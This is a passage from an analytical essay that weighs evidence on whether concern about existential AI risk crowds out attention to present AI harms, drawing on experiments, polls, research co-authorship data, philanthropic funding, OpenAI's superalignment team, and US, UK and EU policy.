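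One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that all three sets would be equally well written.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The table gives the estimated effects of reading the headlines about existential risks.

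| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
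| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted p-values allow for the large number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and an average of three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

People who read the headlines about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing it, as intended. If the distraction hypothesis were right, they should also have become less worried about immediate harms. They mostly did not, and in the first study they became slightly more worried.

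The exception is Study 2, where ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 points. The result missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance by only 0.001, too little to justify ignoring it. But Study 3 tested the same effect on more people, had each of them rate every statement instead of one chosen at random from each category, and found a small rise. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely. An unweighted average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which is too small to concern campaigners much.

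Participants were also far more worried about immediate harms to begin with. They thought AI was more capable of causing these harms than of causing an existential catastrophe, and that such harms were more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about the same.

Hoes claims less for the experiments than some readers do. In a University of Zurich release, she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" happening at the expense of attention to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". It adds, fairly, that Hoes can hardly have been biased in favour of concern about existential risk, since she referred to it as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results.

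Her caution is justified, because participants could rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas a foundation has to divide its money between them. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, which do force a choice, but they tested the distraction hypothesis with ratings. Reading five headlines once is also not much like following the news for three years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, which could happen even if voters' views stayed the same.

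#### The reverse effect

These results all concern how headlines about catastrophic risks affect people's concern about present harms, so they bear on complaints such as Meredith Whittaker's. To find out whether a campaign against deepfakes would make voters complacent about pandemics, researchers would need to have people read about present harms and then rate catastrophic ones.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, one group read only about immediate harms and also rated existential risks, so the data could show whether reading about immediate harms changes those ratings. For Study 3, their article graphs the group's ratings but doesn't report an estimate or a test of the effect. The data are in a public archive, so other researchers could calculate the effect.

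The effect may not be the same in both directions. Worry about immediate harms started high and may be hard to change, because many people have encountered a deepfake or know somebody who fears losing their job. Worry about extinction started lower and may be easier to reduce. But attention to present harms could also increase it, if a story about a chatbot harming a child persuades people that AI companies are careless about everything. The published results are compatible with either possibility.

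#### Which messages move people

Another experiment, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), directly compared 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, by asking 1,063 Americans to judge them. The researchers want the public to demand stricter rules on AI and were looking for the best way to achieve that.

Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each message came up about three times per person. This avoids a common problem with rating scales, where some people give everything a high score.

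Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. This agrees with the British trial in which reading about extinction left people least willing to act.

But messages about weapons of mass destruction, also a catastrophic risk, did better than those about inequality or mental health, which are present harms. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average. The public does not seem to sort AI risks into present and catastrophic. People respond to dangers they can picture, and an engineered epidemic may be easier to picture than human extinction.

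The test cannot measure crowding out because respondents must choose between messages. Some message must come last even if all 18 are persuasive. A respondent who preferred the message about jobs may care about extinction as much as before.

Trippenbach and colleagues expect attention to present harms to increase attention to other AI risks. They argue that campaigns about jobs and children will make AI a bigger political issue, and that politicians will then face demands for measures against AI risks in general. Their evidence for the second step is weaker. They report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the summits that followed, and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Reports of a present harm seem to have made people curious about regulation when years of warnings about catastrophe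 had not. However, someone who searches for "AI regulation" after reading about a suicide probably wants rules on chatbots, and may have no opinion on rules for biological weapons.

Participants in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, the most popular theme, but rarely saw a reason for political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

#### How much attention there is to compete for

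AI as a whole gets little public attention. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the share who mentioned "advancement of computers/technology" never rose above 1% between March and September 2026. In September, 30% mentioned the government or poor leadership and 13% the cost of living. The share who thought first of AI may be even smaller, because people could name more than one problem and the category covers all technology.

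The figures are much higher when pollsters ask about AI directly. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues. The share was 54% among Democratic voters and 34% among Republican voters. About four in ten voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress, according to an AP-NORC poll described in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*.

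The most widespread concerns about AI have little to do with catastrophe. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked politicians who supported building data centres nearby, and only 8% liked them for it. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%.

If so few people name AI as their main concern, campaigners against deepfakes and campaigners against engineered pandemics compete for attention mostly with issues like inflation, and hardly at all with each other. Public attention to both could double without either losing any, so one is unlikely to crowd out the other, at least for now.

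The same figures make competition between the two more likely in Congress. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staff named AI or data centres among the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in the midterm elections. A party leader who also expects AI to matter less to voters than other issues may make time for only one AI bill in a session, and campaigners on present harms and catastrophic risks will then have to fight over what goes into it.

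### Research

Academics who work on AI safety and those who work on AI ethics mostly work separately. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. They then used a language model to discard papers that contained these terms but belonged to neither field.

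The final sample contained 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Nearly 45% of the papers used only safety terms, 46% used only ethics terms, and fewer than 10% used both. Among researchers with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. If two groups of equal size paired up at random, about half of the collaborations would be within one group.

The few links between the fields depend on a small number of people. Only 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of these links. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from their data, the share of collaborations that stayed within one community rose to 90.7%.

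Individual researchers are less divided than their collaborations suggest. Of those with two or more papers, 51% had used both safety and ethics terms. The bar for counting as "mixed" is low, since a single ethics keyword in a career of safety papers is enough.

The separation between the fields doesn't show that they compete, meaning that one loses when the other gains. Heart surgeons and dermatologists rarely write papers together, but a hospital can hire one without dismissing the other. Two researchers who share an office and often publish together may still be rivals for the only permanent job in their department.

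Roytburg and Miller suspect that the accusation of distraction helps keep the communities apart, along with the complaint that ethicists' recommendations are too vague for engineers to use. They did not test either explanation. The fields also differ in their methods and histories, which would keep many people apart even without a quarrel.

One hint against strong competition in their data is that safety and ethics papers together made up only about 6% of the papers they collected. Both fields could therefore grow a good deal by recruiting from the rest of AI research. Whether they can depends on money and jobs, which the data don't cover.

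To find out whether safety and ethics research compete, researchers would need to study a change that directly affected only one of them. For example, if a foundation suddenly doubled its grants for safety research at some universities, researchers could check whether those universities then produced fewer ethics papers than similar universities without the grants. They could also use co-authorship to see whether people had switched fields or newcomers had arrived.

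The separation may still keep methods from passing between the two groups. A method for catching biased models can help catch deceptive ones only if the people who need it hear of it. If they don't, work on present harms becomes less useful for preparation, even if the two don't compete for money.

### Money and influence

Erich Grunewald's 2023 study is the broadest attempt to check for distraction outside the laboratory. Grunewald, who said he was closer to those worried about extinction, looked at five kinds of evidence and thought each was weak by itself.

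Grunewald began with policy, where he found evidence on both sides. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased software, called it "quite comprehensive". But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions about risks concerned subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald thought this was some evidence that existential risk was crowding out present harms, but noted that an international summit has good reason to concentrate on dangers that cross borders.

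Grunewald then examined Google searches. Interest in algorithmic bias and in most prominent critics of the industry was at least as high after the warnings of spring 2023 as before. ChatGPT might have raised interest in AI generally, so he used a statistical model to control for this. Most effects of interest in existential risk on the other searches were too small to distinguish from zero. Searches for copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of added interest in existential risk, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about the same amount. The model assumes that no hidden factor affected both searches for existential risk and the other searches, which Grunewald admitted was probably false.

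Critics of the industry also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the period when warnings about extinction were in the news. Some may have done so because they were arguing against the warnings. If so, the warnings brought them an audience, though perhaps that audience was more interested in the argument than in the victims of biased software.

His funding data are the most relevant to crowding out. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the warnings, it gave $1.33 million over three years, raising the yearly amount from about $114,000 to about $443,000. Ford also increased its yearly funding for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies said they would spend over $200 million on efforts to address AI's current harms.

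These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding for work on present harms. Funding may still have grown more slowly than it otherwise would have, and a grant announced in August may reflect a decision made before the spring. Grunewald accepted that moderately bad effects might take longer to appear.

The last comparison was with environmentalism, where people rarely complain that warnings about climate tipping points distract from the decline of birds. Grunewald was not convinced by it because he suspected that hardly any environmentalists care only about the nearer harms, which would leave few people with a reason to complain.

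Much of this is now out of date. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the best example of a policy covering both present harms and catastrophic risks lasted less than 15 months. But philanthropic funding has kept growing. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on issues such as work, education and democracy. These foundations evidently remained interested in AI's effects on society despite two and a half years of prominent warnings about extinction.

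The $500 million is weaker evidence about whether funding work on present harms takes money from preparing for catastrophes. The foundations that gave it also support labour rights and the arts and would probably not have given it to biosecurity, so k for that money may be close to zero. For a donor who already pays for both kinds of work from one AI budget, k could be much higher, and an average across all donors would hide this difference.

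### Staff and computing power

A company or government institute does have a single budget, so it is the most likely place for one kind of work to displace another. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised share of computing power and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike said publicly that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

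This is good evidence that work on catastrophic risk can lose out to other work when a company divides its resources. But Leike's complaint was about products, and he did not say that OpenAI had given the chips to people removing bias or protecting vulnerable users. Competition for computing power is easy to see because a chip serving customers cannot run an experiment at the same time.

A frontier developer's largest expense is training and running models for customers. A team that protects teenagers and a team that studies deception may both be short of computing power because the company uses it for that instead. Anyone who thinks a company should work less on present harms to prepare for catastrophes should therefore consider this expense first.

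The British government made a clearer choice between the two kinds of work. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and AI help with chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

This is only partly a case of catastrophic risk pushing out present harm. The government also gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office on present harms such as fraud and the use of AI to create images of child sexual abuse. It sorted the institute's work by whether it concerned crime and national security, which included some present harms and excluded others.

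The timing suggests another possible reason for dropping "bias" from the institute's remit. Three days before the announcement, Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance criticised heavy regulation. Ministers who wanted good relations with Washington had a reason to drop the word even if the institute's cyber team needed no extra staff. To show that cyber work had displaced work on bias, an investigator would need to know what the institute's staff did before and after the change, and whether anyone moved from bias to cyber.

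### Laws

In the autumn of 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed both SB 53, on catastrophic AI risk, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, which suggests that the state had room for more than one kind of AI law. SB 243 requires companies that offer such chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children that they are talking to a machine.

California's legislature passed the two bills in the same session and the governor signed them two weeks apart, so work on one did not prevent the other. But the legislature sends the governor hundreds of bills a year, which makes it easier to find time for two on AI than it would be in Congress.

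SB 53 and SB 243 both became law, but either may still have been weakened. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. He said the bill was so broad that it might amount to a ban on children using these products. Another possible explanation is that signing SB 53 had made him less willing to oppose the AI industry again. His record is compatible with both explanations, and we cannot test what he would have done without SB 53.

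The federal dispute over preemption is a better test, because politicians have proposed to protect one kind of state law and not the other. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his advisers to draft a law that would override many state AI laws but leave state protections for children in place. He made no such exception for state laws on catastrophic risk.

A law that overrode SB 53 would do so whether or not it exempted child-safety laws, but the exemption could weaken opposition to it. Child-safety groups helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and they may have no reason to help again if a new proposal exempts the laws they care about. People who want rules on biological and cyber risks would then have to oppose the proposal without them.

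That nearly happened in 2025. Just before the Senate voted, Marsha Blackburn agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, to cut it from ten years to five and exempt laws on children's online safety. Critics said the exemption was too weak to protect those laws. Within about a day, Blackburn abandoned the compromise and moved to strike the whole moratorium, which the Senate then did. If the exemption had been stronger, she might have kept to the deal, and the moratorium might have blocked laws such as SB 53 while sparing laws on chatbots and children.

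Of these cases, this one comes closest to showing how protecting against a present harm could weaken protection against a catastrophe, but that did not happen. The exemptions offered since then have not divided the opposition either. Campaigners who cited harm to children opposed both the White House's plan and the Obernolte-Trahan draft in 2026. As long as child-safety groups distrust the exemptions, they have their own reasons to defend state laws, which helps those who fear catastrophes.

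In the European Union, efforts to address present harms fared worse. Under the AI Act's original timetable, duties for many "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, would begin in August 2026. The European Commission would gain the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the same month. The EU postponed the duties, but the Commission's powers began on time.

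Europe's two sets of rules were not equally ready. The technical standards companies needed for high-risk systems were late, and businesses in many industries had lobbied for a delay. The rules for general-purpose models apply to far fewer companies, and most of the leading ones had already signed the Code of Practice. A rejected job applicant could reasonably conclude that Europe had put systemic risk first, but these differences offer another explanation. The rules for general-purpose models also require developers to respect copyright and document their models, so they are not only about catastrophes.

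The delay is weak evidence of crowding out, because Europe divides the work between different bodies. Standards organisations, which rely heavily on experts from industry, write the technical standards, while the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models. Few of the people who could have finished the standards sooner were working on the rules for general-purpose models, though officials busy with those rules may still have neglected the standards.
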